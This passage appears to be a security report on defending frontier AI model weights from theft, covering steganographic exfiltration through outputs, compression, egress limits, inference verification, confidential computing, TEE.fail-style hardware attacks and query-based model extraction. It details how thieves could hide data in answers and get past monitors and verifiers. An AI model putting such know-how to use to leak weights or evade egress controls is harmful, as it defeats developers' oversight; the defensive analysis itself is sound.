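| What each user receives | Bits per user per day | Days, full size | Chance of success | Days, at 1/32 | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 240,000 | 6,000 | 0.2% | 188 | 83% |
| Text and images | 12.2 million | 118 | 89% | 3.7 | 99.6% |
| Text, images and voice | 243 million | 5.9 | 99.4% | 0.19 | over 99.9% |
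| Text, images, voice and video | 9.2 billion | 0.16 | over 99.9% | 0.005 | over 99.9% |

One picture a day multiplies the traffic by 51, which helps the thief more than compressing the weights 32-fold. In the video case, the thief can move the full-size weights out in under four hours.

### How far the weights can shrink

Developers who quantise a model need it to run quickly afterwards, but a thief can accept a file that is useless until he repairs it. Brown and colleagues therefore compressed models much harder than usual, then expanded them and fine-tuned them to recover the lost quality. They measured the result on the MMLU exam.

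| Model | Bits per parameter | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | none | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 7.9-fold | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 13.9-fold | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | none | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5.3-fold | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7.1-fold | 61.2 |
| | about 1.5 | about 10.5-fold | 48.5 |

At 1.15 bits, which Brown and colleagues round up to 16-fold compression, the smaller model loses only 1.6 points. The same repair training applied to random weights produced a score no better than guessing, so the compressed file did carry the model's knowledge.

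The larger model, Qwen2-7B, did much worse. At about 1.5 bits it scored below the uncompressed Qwen2-1.5B, so a thief would have been better off stealing the smaller model. It still scored higher than the 34.0 from the standard quantisation method, but at 3 bits the two methods were level. The amount of repair training may explain the difference between the models, since Qwen2-1.5B got a billion tokens and Qwen2-7B only 50 million. Testing this would require a run that gives both models the same number of tokens.

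The paper's abstract claims compression of 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs". The upper end rests on Llama-3-70B, whose weights Brown and colleagues compressed to 0.1 bits each, a 160-fold reduction, with little error, measured as the average squared difference between the original and restored weights. They lacked the computing resources to test the compressed model's performance, and a small average error in the weights does not guarantee that a model still works. Their finding that larger models compress with less error is a reason to take compression on this scale seriously, but they have not yet shown that it preserves a model's abilities.

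Even the factor of 1/32 in the worked example, or 0.5 bits per parameter, is slightly beyond anything in the table. At 1.15 bits, the best-supported level, the text-only theft takes 431 days and succeeds 65% of the time. That is still far above 0.2%, so a developer who judges the risk by the size of the original file will underestimate it. But MMLU tests short answers, and compression may do more damage to the long tasks that make a frontier model worth stealing. The thief also needs enough hardware to fine-tune the whole model, which takes more memory than running it, and this favours states over small criminal groups.

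### How much the estimate depends on its assumptions

The 200,000 accounts are an upper limit. Brown and colleagues assumed 100 million daily users and guessed that an attacker could control 0.2% of them before anyone became suspicious. With 2,000 accounts, the compressed text-only theft would take 51 years.

But Brown and colleagues' average user reads far less than people who now work with coding agents. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a 2026 post by security researchers, gives a rough tally for about 20 colleagues of around 5 GB of model output a week, or 36 MB per person per day. That is more than 1,000 times the 30 KB in the text-only case. If the tally is roughly right, a few hundred heavy accounts could carry as much data as Brown and colleagues' 200,000. Heavy accounts are easier to watch, though, and the developer may know who pays for them.

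The model omits another obstacle, which is that the attacker has to pay for the tokens. The 188-day theft requires about 250 billion output tokens, which would cost about $6 million at an illustrative price of $25 per million. Without compression, the theft would cost about $200 million, roughly RAND's figure for the cost of training Gemini Ultra. A thief with free accounts or control over the billing system would pay less.

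The constant detection rate is the weakest assumption. A rate of 0.1% a day means an intrusion lasts 1,000 days on average, which fits RAND's finding that skilled intruders often stay hidden for years. But those intruders may not have been sending hundreds of megabytes a day through fake customers. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out any rise in the risk of detection as the attacker becomes more active.

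Suppose instead that each account adds the same small amount to the daily risk. Using ten times as many accounts then makes the theft ten times shorter but each day about ten times riskier, and the two effects cancel. The chance of success therefore stays at 83% for any number of accounts, although weights that take 51 years to steal will be obsolete by the time the theft is complete.

Better monitoring helps a text-only service much more than one that also sends images. If the developer of a text-only service raises the detection rate from 0.1% to 1% a day, the chance of successfully stealing the compressed weights falls from 83% to 15%. When the service also sends images, a theft that takes 3.7 days still succeeds about 68% of the time at a detection rate of 10% a day. The developer then has to limit how fast data can leave before better detection can help much.

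### Limits on outgoing data

In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt argued for a hard cap on outgoing data in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research. A cap of 100 GB a day limits theft to 100 GB a day, even if the intruder controls every computer behind it. Greenblatt suggested using a cable that physically cannot carry data faster than the cap allows, with several independent devices counting the bits. The cap has to cover the whole site, since 10,000 servers could otherwise each leak a ten-thousandth of the model.

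He hoped to prevent theft altogether, not just delay it. He argued that a developer's best model might not write many more tokens in its lifetime than it has parameters. Training used about 20 tokens per parameter under the rules of thumb of the time, and if customers wanted vastly more text than that, training a better model would be worthwhile. With enough compression of the answers, total uploads might then stay below the size of the weights, so a thief could never finish copying them.

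Recent estimates suggest that limiting outgoing data is unlikely to delay the theft of a popular model for long. The 2026 post puts OpenAI's output at about 1 TB of text a day, and the size of a frontier model at about 1 TB as well. One commenter estimated 1 to 10 TB for each, counting the output of a single data centre. These are guesses based on public figures, and they include text from weaker models, which Greenblatt's argument left out. Still, if a service sends out a model's worth of text every day or so, a limit high enough to let customers' answers through would allow an intruder with full use of the connection to copy the weights in about a day.

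An intruder could not use the whole connection, because every customer would stop getting answers and somebody would notice. The intruder can use the spare capacity that the developer keeps for busy periods, plus whatever data can be hidden in real answers. A tighter limit on outgoing data leaves less spare capacity.

Compressing the answers allows a tighter limit. In Greenblatt's scheme, a second, weaker model runs both inside and outside the protected area. It predicts each token, and the inner machine sends only the information needed to correct its predictions. The outer machine rebuilds the full text and passes it to the customer. The weaker model can sit outside because its theft would not matter much.

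In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested this on real chatbot conversations. A small general model reduced the text to 18% of its size, and versions adapted to particular topics reduced it to 9%. They estimate in their post that the first reduction would extend one day of protection to five days, and the second to ten.

The gain is smaller against the attacker in Brown and colleagues' model because he could already use only a tenth of the text. He hides about 24,000 bits a day in one user's ten pages. Compressed to 9% of their original size, those pages total roughly 10,000 bits, so the cap cuts his rate by a little more than half.

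Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues also tested a method that sends only ten bits per problem out of the data centre. A weak model outside attempts the problem and asks ten yes-or-no questions about its solution, which the strong model inside answers with one bit each. This corrected 23 to 72% of the problems that only stronger models had solved on the easier tests, and 7 to 38% on the harder ones. However, the weak model often did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so much of the improvement came from making it check its work. They say the method is not ready for use.

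Developers can also run the language model on separate servers from the models that make pictures and sound. The language model then sends only a short written request to the picture server, and the large files leave from machines that don't hold its weights. In Brown and colleagues' example, this raises the time needed to move the language model's weights out from 3.7 days back to 188. Separating the servers doesn't help if one model produces everything, and the picture model's weights could still be moved out at the faster rate.

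In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025), Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" and said it expected to lower the limits over time. These controls did not require Greenblatt's full scheme. He gave only a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break in physically, and a 60% chance that they would be a useful line of defence. The 25% estimate now looks high, while the 60% looks about right or even low.

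### Inspecting traffic and changing the weights

A server that only runs a model sends repetitive traffic, which makes anything unusual easier to spot. Inspection software can check that every outgoing message is text in the expected format and block anything that looks like raw weights. Karvonen proposed a further filter, in which a language model measures how surprising each message is. Nonsense text used to carry data gets a very high score. The filter takes few resources to run and should stop a careless thief, but a skilled one can write messages that carry data and still read naturally.

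Two other defences alter the weights themselves. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a penalty for regular patterns among its weights, because compression exploits such patterns. The compressed file grew by only 3 to 10%, which would add between six and 19 days to the 188-day theft.

The other idea, proposed by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood in 2023, is to keep changing the weights without changing what the model does. Some parts of a model use two grids of weights, A and B, only through their product AB. The developer can multiply A by another grid and B by that grid's inverse without changing AB. If the server does this every few minutes, pieces stolen at different times should no longer fit together.

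Brown and colleagues tried this defence and then defeated it. Because the product never changes, a thief can use it to convert every piece to one standard form. They did this for a layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B and got it working again after a few tens of training steps. Repairing all the layers at once was much harder, so the defence might still take a thief some effort to undo. They preferred a forensic watermark, but that only helps trace a copy after the theft.

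### Recomputing the answers

Checking whether the model would really have written an answer is a stronger test than checking whether the answer looks natural. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for the stronger test. The server draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, using random numbers that a formula generates from a starting value, the seed. Anyone who has the model, the question and the seed can repeat the draw and should get the same token. A thief who changes tokens to carry data creates differences between the answer sent and the repeated draw.

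The service logs each question, answer and seed, and a separate trusted server recomputes a random selection. The server processes each selected answer in a single pass and works out, for every position, which token the model should have chosen. This uses the hardware three to five times more efficiently than generating the answers again, or more with long texts.

Repeating a query sometimes gives a different answer even when nobody has tampered with the output. Chips add long lists of numbers in varying order, which slightly changes the rounding and can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. When the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the same question 1,000 times with the same seed, the answers had a single continuation at about 95% of points and split in two at about 5%. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own machines, the figure for a single continuation was 99.8%.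 A developer that tightly controls its hardware can therefore check outputs more strictly.

The verifier estimates how likely ordinary rounding differences are to produce each token, and accepts only tokens above a threshold. This limits how much data a thief can send, whatever encoding they use. If the verifier would accept k different tokens at some position, the choice between them carries at most log₂ k bits, which is zero for one token and one bit for two. With no verifier, a choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens carries about 17 bits. If 2% of positions allow two tokens and the rest allow one, the average limit is 0.02 bits per token.

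Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues tested four open-weight models of 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 real chat prompts. For the largest, Qwen3-30B, an undetected thief could use less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum, so the theft would take at least 200 times as long. In their example of a 1 TB model and "1000Gb" of traffic a day, it would take more than 200 days instead of about one. This is correct only if "Gb" means gigabytes. It normally means gigabits, and at 1,000 gigabits a day the unprotected theft would take eight days.

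The paper also gives two different false-positive rates, 10⁻² (1%) in the abstract and 10⁻²% (0.01%) in the list of contributions. The graphs use a percentage scale, so 0.01% is probably the intended figure. The rate applies to single tokens, so at 0.01% about one honest 500-token answer in 20 contains a false alarm, and at 1% nearly every answer does. Even at the lower rate, a developer can't treat each flag as an attack and has to look for users or machines with too many flags. The paper leaves open how best to do that.

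The 200-fold slowdown is measured against a thief who could use every bit of the text. Brown and colleagues' attacker manages about 3.6 bits per token. Reducing that to 0.085 bits (0.5% of 17) slows him by a factor of about 42, so his 188 days become nearly 8,000, or more than 21 years. This is still a very good result, well beyond what compression-resistant training achieved, but it applies only to text, on models far smaller than the ones worth stealing.

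Verification works only if the verifier runs code that hasn't been tampered with, the logs are complete, and the thief can't predict which answers will be checked. Choosing answers at random meets the last condition, and the sample can be small. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. But sampling reveals a theft only after it has begun, and a check that takes a day can't stop a theft that takes an hour, so the verifier also needs an egress limit to slow the theft down.

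The thief must also have no influence over the random numbers. Otherwise, he could hide data in the choice of seed, and every token would still pass. Rinberg and colleagues let outside attackers choose their own seeds in their main threat model, but rule this out in their appendix on trust. A developer would be safer following the appendix, which would mean stopping customers from setting seeds, even though some do so to make their results repeatable.

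The guarantees also assume that the developer has closed every hidden channel, meaning any way of sending information other than the text. The verifier needs its own copy of the weights, which gives intruders another machine to attack. This machine is easier to protect than the first, since it serves no customers and has to send out little more than a verdict on each answer.

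## Encrypting weights while they run

Any machine that runs a model, or checks its answers, needs a readable copy of the weights. Developers can encrypt the files on disk and during transfer across a network, and a thief who copies them there gets nothing useful without the key. But the server must decrypt the weights before it can answer the first question, and it keeps them decrypted in memory for as long as the model is in service. On an ordinary server, anyone who controls the operating system can copy that memory, and so can anyone who controls the hypervisor, the program that cloud companies use to divide one computer among several customers.

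Confidential computing, one of the seven measures that RAND urged on AI companies in 2024, keeps the weights out of reach of both. The server decrypts them only inside a part of the hardware that its own administrators cannot look into, and it gets the key only after proving which software it is running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains how this would work for a large model. (Pattern Labs, a security company, now calls itself Irregular.)

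### From encrypted file to running model

The developer first encrypts the weights and stores the key in a key management service, which uses it only under rules the developer sets. The developer can then keep the encrypted files in ordinary cloud storage.

To run the model, the cloud provider starts a program inside a trusted execution environment, also called an enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so the operating system and the hypervisor can read only scrambled data. The processor also switches off the debugging tools engineers normally use to inspect a running program.

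As the enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads, a procedure called measured boot. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and changing one character of the file changes the hash completely. Measured boot records which software started but doesn't block any of it. A separate feature, secure boot, blocks software that lacks an approved signature from starting.

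The hardware then signs the hashes with a private key to produce an attestation document. Anyone who checks the signature can confirm that a genuine chip is running exactly this software. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the factory fuses the signing key into each Blackwell GPU, and software never has access to it. An NVIDIA system needs evidence from both the GPU and the Intel or AMD processor beside it, which an NVIDIA service compares with known good values.

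The enclave also creates a new key pair and includes the public key in the attestation document, which it sends to the key service. If the hashes match a version the developer has approved, the service uses that public key to encrypt the key that decrypts the weights, and sends back the result. Only the enclave has the matching private key, so an eavesdropper cannot decrypt the reply.

Finally, the enclave decrypts the weights and sends them over an encrypted link to the GPU. The GPU keeps them unencrypted in its private memory, which the rest of the server cannot read, and the model starts answering questions. Attestation normally happens once, at startup, so it doesn't delay individual answers.

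| Step | What the developer has to trust | Who is kept out |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the encrypted files | The encryption | Anyone who copies only the files |
| Protected memory | The processor's design and its built-in software | Cloud administrators, other customers, hackers who control the operating system |
| Boot and attestation | The chip makers' signing keys and the service that checks signatures | Anyone who has altered the software |
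| Key release | The key service, and everyone who can edit its rules | Machines running unapproved software |
| Inference | The GPU, and every piece of code in the approved program | Staff with accounts on the server |

The key service is the easiest of these to get wrong. The most convenient choice is the cloud provider's own, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief who takes over the developer's administrator account there can edit one rule and decrypt the weights without using an enclave. The provider could also bypass the rules. In the critics' example, a senior Amazon executive decides to take a copy of Claude. Confidential computing would stop him from having an administrator copy a server's memory, but it would help much less if Amazon also held the key.

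A developer can instead run a key service on its own machines, but this is harder to build well. For SL4 and SL5, RAND requires the key to be created and kept inside the enclave. This is awkward because some enclaves have no permanent storage and lose the key when they shut down.

### What the protection costs

Protection slows the traffic between the processor and the GPU, but barely slows the GPU's own calculations. For *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran each model on the same server with protection on and off. The processor sends the GPU a stream of small commands, and encrypting each one adds about 12 microseconds. One model, run on the serving program vLLM, needed about 185 commands for each step of its answers. That added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5, so the server produced a third fewer tokens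 per second.

Engineers can avoid most of this delay by bundling the commands in advance. The GPU also waits while the processor fetches each finished token, but a patch can move that copying into the background. Encrypting the data that GPUs send one another adds a further delay, which no patch removes.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested the H100, an older GPU that many data centres still use.

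| Model and setting | Hardware | Loss of speed | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, unpatched software | One B200 | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 72 billion, patched software | One B200 | Mostly about 1% or less, 6.5% at worst | Asad and Grunseid |
| 229 billion, answers of 2,048 tokens | Four B200s | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| The same | Eight B200s | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
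| The same, answers of 256 tokens | Eight B200s | 14% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 397 billion, 14 settings | B300 server | 1.0–7.5% | NVIDIA |
| 7 billion and 30 billion | One H100 | 15.0% and 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |

NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal speed, but only two of the 14 settings tested lost 2% or less, and the average loss was just under 4%. NVIDIA sells the chips, and Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai, so both sources have a stake in the results. But Asad and Grunseid also publish unfavorable results, which makes the rest of their findings easier to believe.

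Wang and colleagues report their gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the protected speed rather than the normal one. Dividing this way gives the extra hardware needed to handle the same traffic. A 3% loss requires about 3% more GPUs, and a 39% loss requires 64% more. Companies would not want to buy 64% more GPUs, so for now the cost depends more on the engineers' skill than on the choice of chip.

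Loading the weights is much slower than usual. Asad and Grunseid measured only 3.5 to 10 GB a second into each protected GPU. At those speeds, the 610 GB version of Mistral Large 4, spread over four GPUs, would still load in 15 to 45 seconds, and the server has to do this only when it starts.

Training is a harder case. On eight GPUs, each training step took 11 to 13% longer in the better configurations and 24% longer in one that used 8-bit numbers. Frontier developers train on thousands of GPUs in many servers. A protected B200 cannot send data straight to the network hardware, so every transfer between servers has to go through the processor first, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much time that adds. NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 helps somewhat because it extends protection to a whole rack of 72 GPUs, but a large training run needs many racks.

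### Who offers it and who uses it

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell some form of confidential computing in their clouds, and NVIDIA supports it on three generations of GPUs. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal on 21 October 2026 for frontier developers that run models on dedicated servers in other companies' data centres. The developer operates and verifies these servers itself, so it doesn't have to trust the data centre's software or administrators.

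NVIDIA says Dell and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, use confidential computing to protect model weights on customers' own premises. It also says its GPUs will help expand Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which Apple built mainly to protect users' privacy. In a survey that VentureBeat cites, 18% of organisations already had confidential computing in production and 57% were testing it. The Confidential Computing Consortium, which promotes the technology, took part in that research, and the figures cover every kind of data, so they are weak evidence of how many organisations protect model weights this way.

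Anthropic described itself in 2025 as "researching and building" such a system, not as using one. It faces a particular difficulty because it runs Claude on Amazon's and Google's chips as well as NVIDIA's. Google's chips did not yet support confidential computing, according to elsiejang1 in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter post written after November 2025. A thief needs only one copy and will look for it on the least protected chip, so protecting only the NVIDIA machines would improve Anthropic's security by much less than their share of its traffic.

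### Attacks by people who can touch the machine

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. The attacker needs physical access to a server to place a device called an interposer between its processor and memory and record what passes between them, according to SecurityWeek. The equipment costs under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025), while earlier work had assumed about $170,000. Battering RAM and WireTap, two related attacks on an older type of memory, had appeared a few weeks earlier.

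The recorded data are encrypted, but Intel and AMD use encryption that always turns the same value at the same place in memory into the same scrambled output. An observer can therefore see when values repeat, and the researchers used these patterns to work out secret keys, including attestation keys from fully updated machines.

A thief who has a server's attestation key can sign a false document claiming that an unprotected computer is a protected one. The signature is valid and the hashes are right, so the key service sends him the key that decrypts the weights. The researchers showed that they could pass NVIDIA's checks while running GPU work with no protection, though they did not steal a frontier model. A developer can limit the damage by accepting only chips on its own list. The thief then has to open one of those machines rather than any server with the same type of processor.

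SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix. Both companies consider physical attacks outside the scope of these products. This is consistent with *TEE.fail*, Georgia Tech's page on the attack, which describes such hardware as protection against someone who has taken over the machine's software. But many buyers want confidential computing so that they don't have to trust a cloud operator, whose staff can open the servers.

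RAND asks for more protection than the chip makers promise. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that enclaves for SL4 and SL5 must include protection against physical attack. A server that TEE.fail can break does not meet that condition by itself, however well the developer has configured it, so the developer also needs locked cages, cameras and guards it can trust. RAND's weakest class of attacker could afford the equipment for TEE.fail but would not be able to get an hour alone with the right server.

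Other attacks need no physical access. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, a 2023 software-only attack on AMD's enclaves, and a flaw Google found in 2025 in how AMD processors check updates to their built-in code. Chip makers can often patch such flaws, but the developer must then also set its key service to reject unpatched machines.

### Reading weights from signals

A chip's faint electromagnetic signals and its power use vary slightly with the numbers it processes. BarraCUDA, an attack first described in 2023, used electromagnetic measurements to recover parameters of image-recognition networks running on NVIDIA's Jetson Nano, a hand-sized computer for devices such as robots. Such networks usually have millions of parameters, and a model with a trillion is 100,000 times the size of one with ten million.

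Besides the problem of size, the attacker has to measure the same chip many times at close range, and a data-centre GPU sits under a heavy cooling system, processes many customers' queries at once and holds only part of the model. These obstacles don't make the attack impossible, but a thief who can spend that long beside the server would probably do better with an interposer.

Unmitigated Risk also lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by watching encrypted memory change. It relied on the same general weakness as TEE.fail, so it is a more direct warning to enclave designers than BarraCUDA.

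### Computing without decrypting

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the chip. It lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers, producing an encrypted result that only the key holder can read. A thief who copied all of the server's memory would get nothing usable.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that the technique was not yet mature enough for the scale and speed that AI models require. Encrypted numbers take up far more space than ordinary ones. Each operation also adds a little error, which the computer must periodically clear with a slow extra step. Estimates of the total slowdown are commonly a factor of thousands or more. At a factor of 1,000, a server that generates 100 tokens a second would generate one every ten seconds.

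Even with much faster methods, a model with encrypted weights would produce logits encrypted under the developer's key, so a machine holding that key would have to decrypt them before the service could choose each token. Attackers would then target that machine, although it would be small and would never hold the weights.

### Which thefts the hardware stops

A well-configured system keeps the weights unreadable to a hacker who has taken over the server's operating system, a cloud administrator who copies its memory, or a thief who steals the disks. These are a large share of the attackers that a developer renting space in other companies' data centres has to worry about.

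The protection begins only once the weights are encrypted. If training took place on ordinary machines, unencrypted copies may remain there or in backups, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend destroying them. The program inside the enclave, which includes an operating system and large libraries such as PyTorch, can also have bugs. An intruder who exploits one to break into the program can read the weights as easily as the program does. Limits on outgoing data would then be the main thing slowing the theft.

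Enclaves offer little protection against someone who controls the approved program. Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether that program leaks the weights. Suppose an engineer adds a few lines that send the weights out in small pieces and gets the new version approved. The hardware measures the program correctly, and the key service finds its hash on the approved list and gives it the key to the weights. Someone who controls the computer that builds the program can do the same without changing the source code.

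The remedy is to require two people to authorise every new version. Reviewers read the source code, and two teams build the program separately and check that their files match exactly, which exposes anything added during the build. The key service also has to reject retired versions, because a thief could otherwise start one with a known flaw and exploit it.

All this is manageable if the program seldom changes, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic think a well-designed one might not need to. So far, though, the speed tests suggest that it will. Asad and Grunseid cut the loss of speed on a single GPU from more than a third to about 1% by patching the serving software, and a developer would have to review every such patch before its key service accepted the new version. Companies that compete on speed and price will be tempted to hurry those reviews, which would make it easier for a dishonest engineer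 to get a harmful change approved.

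## What queries to a hosted model can recover

Encryption and guarded servers can protect the weight files, but a hosted model computes every answer from its weights, so enough answers may reveal something about them. An attacker might want the exact parameters, or settle for a functionally equivalent model, which has different parameters but gives the same output for every input, or for an imitation that merely does similar work. Researchers have recovered exact or equivalent copies of very small models. They have extracted a single layer from commercial language models, and anyone who wants the rest has to imitate it.

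### Solving for the weights of a simple model

A bank might use a logistic regression, one of the simplest models that learn from data, to estimate whether a borrower will default. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a bias, and converts the total into a probability. With two inputs, the formula is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b))

Rearranged, it becomes:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

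A customer who knows p can calculate the left-hand side. The right-hand side has three unknowns, w₁, w₂ and b, so three well-chosen queries are enough to find them all.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.2689 | −1 | b = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.7311 | 1 | w₁ + b = 1, so w₁ = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.0180 | −4 | w₂ + b = −4, so w₂ = −3 |

The customer can test the solution by predicting the answer for (1, 1), which should be 0.119. A model with d inputs has d weights and one bias, so recovering them takes d + 1 queries.

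In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used queries to copy models they had trained themselves. Logistic regressions with two possible answers took 41 queries on average, which would have cost less than ten cents per model at Google's prices. On Amazon's service, the researchers used 650 queries to copy a model that recognises handwritten digits, which took 70 seconds. A small neural network with 2,225 parameters was harder to copy because its equations are not linear, but after 11,125 queries the copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test cases.

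The attack depends on precise probabilities. If the service in the example rounded them to two decimal places, the customer would calculate weights of 1.99 and −2.90. If it returned only the more likely answer, the customer would have no equation to solve. With only the answers, Tramèr and colleagues still built copies that agreed with their targets on more than 99% of inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

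### Reading weights from the bends in a neural network

Many neural networks consist of ReLU neurons, which add up their weighted inputs and a bias, then output the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. As an input changes gradually, the network's output follows a straight line that bends wherever a neuron switches on or off. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) showed how to work out the weights from these bends.

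Suppose a neuron has weights of 3 and −4 on two inputs, and the network multiplies its output by 2. An attacker finds an input at which this neuron is about to switch and measures how much the slope of the network's output changes there. The slope changes by 2 × 3 = 6 along the first input and by 2 × 4 = 8 along the second. When the attacker increases both inputs together, it changes by only 2 × |3 − 4| = 2, so the weights have opposite signs and their ratio is 3 to −4.

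An attacker cannot separate the multiplier on a neuron's output from the neuron's weights and bias, but this makes no difference to how the copy behaves. A neuron with weights of 3 and −4 and a multiplier of 2 gives the same output as one with weights of 6 and −8 and a multiplier of 1, provided that the bias doubles too. Reordering the neurons in a layer has no effect on the output either. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) points out that these symmetries prevent any attack that sees only inputs and outputs from recovering the exact original. The most an attacker can get is a functionally equivalent model, which in practice researchers take to mean one whose outputs differ from the original's by no more than a tiny amount on all, or nearly all, inputs.

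The attacker still has to determine the signs of each neuron's weights. A neuron that switches on at a certain point bends the output in the same way as one that switches off there, so the weights could be 3 and −4 or −3 and 4. Carlini and colleagues tried every combination of signs in a layer, which is feasible for a few tens of neurons. A layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ combinations, far too many for any computer to try.

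Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a faster way to recover the neurons' signs. They change the input slightly in a direction that affects one neuron much more than the others. The change shows up in the output if that neuron is on and is blocked if it is off. A single trial can mislead, so they repeat it at 200 points. With this method and two others for particular layers, they found all 2,048 signs in a network of 1.2 million parameters in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. Once an attacker has recovered a layer, he can calculate its outputs and start on the next layer.

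The researchers did not recover all of that network from queries. Their experiment assumed the sizes of the weights were known and found only their signs, as Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) note in *Navigating the Deep*. The 2020 method for finding the sizes had failed in practice beyond the third layer. Liu's team corrected several of its errors and attacked networks with eight hidden layers, using only queries. They recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight neurons per layer, and the copy's output was within 0.036% of the original's on 73% of the input space.

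All these attacks require the attacker to know the architecture. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that does not. The attacker guesses that a layer has one neuron, then two, and so on, and can recognise wrong guesses by the traces they leave in the calculations. Hiding the architecture therefore gives a small ReLU network little protection.

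| Network | Parameters | What the attack recovered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 128 neurons | 100,480 | Everything, with about 3 million queries in under an hour | Carlini and colleagues, 2020 |
| Eight hidden layers of 256 | 1.2 million | Signs only | Canales-Martínez and colleagues |
| Eight hidden layers of 8 | Up to about 25,000 | Almost everything | Liu and colleagues |
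| Two hidden layers of 64 | About 55,000 | Everything, including the architecture, with 8 to 14 million queries in 44 minutes to 2.5 hours | Shen and colleagues |

The largest complete recovery in the table dates from 2020. Since then, attacks have improved by reaching deeper layers and needing less prior knowledge, but a model with a trillion parameters is still ten million times larger than any model in the "everything" rows.

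The access these attacks require may be a bigger obstacle than model size. The attacker must be able to enter any numbers, change them by tiny amounts, and see the raw output computed in 64-bit arithmetic. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) rules these attacks out for its own image models partly because those models calculate with 16-bit numbers. Language models take tokens as input, and there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog", so an attacker cannot find a bend by changing the input gradually. Many also use smooth functions, which have no bends, and components the attacks cannot handle, such as attention, which lets a model relate distant words.

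Researchers are removing some of these restrictions for small networks. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) deals with services that return only a label, and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) deals with the convolutional networks common in image recognition. Some results, however, depend on access that no outsider would have. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) recovered 51 to 57 neurons in the deepest hidden layer of a network that uses Leaky ReLU, and none in the version that uses ordinary ReLU. They had access to the target's parameters and internal values, so the experiment compares the two kinds of neuron but is weak evidence about the danger to a hosted model.

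### One layer of a commercial language model

The attacks on ReLU networks start at the input and work forwards. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, started at the output instead, where a language model's last step is a plain matrix multiplication:

z = W · h

Here h is the hidden vector, a list of numbers that sums up the model's processing of the text so far. Its length is the model's width. The matrix W has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and z is the resulting list of logits. One version of Meta's LLaMA has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so it computes 32,000 logits from only 4,096 numbers.

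An attacker can work out a model's width from its logits. Suppose a model has five tokens and a width of two. Each response contains five logits and is a weighted sum of the same two lists of five numbers, the columns of the final weight matrix W. Two responses normally won't be multiples of each other, but a third will always be a combination of those two, which tells the attacker that the width is two. For a real model, the attacker collects responses until every new one is a combination of earlier ones. The number of independent responses is the rank of the matrix they form, and it equals the width.

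Computers round their results, so no response is an exact combination of the others. The researchers therefore calculated singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes to the set of responses, and looked for the point where they drop sharply to almost zero. For the open-weight model Pythia-1.4B, whose width is 2,048, the drop came at 2,047.

The same responses also reveal the final layer, up to an unknown linear transformation. By factorising the matrix of responses, the attacker obtains W · G, where G is some grid of numbers as wide and as high as the model's width. More queries will not tell him what G is. A model with W · G as its final layer and G⁻¹ · h as its hidden vector would produce exactly the same logits, because G and G⁻¹ cancel out:

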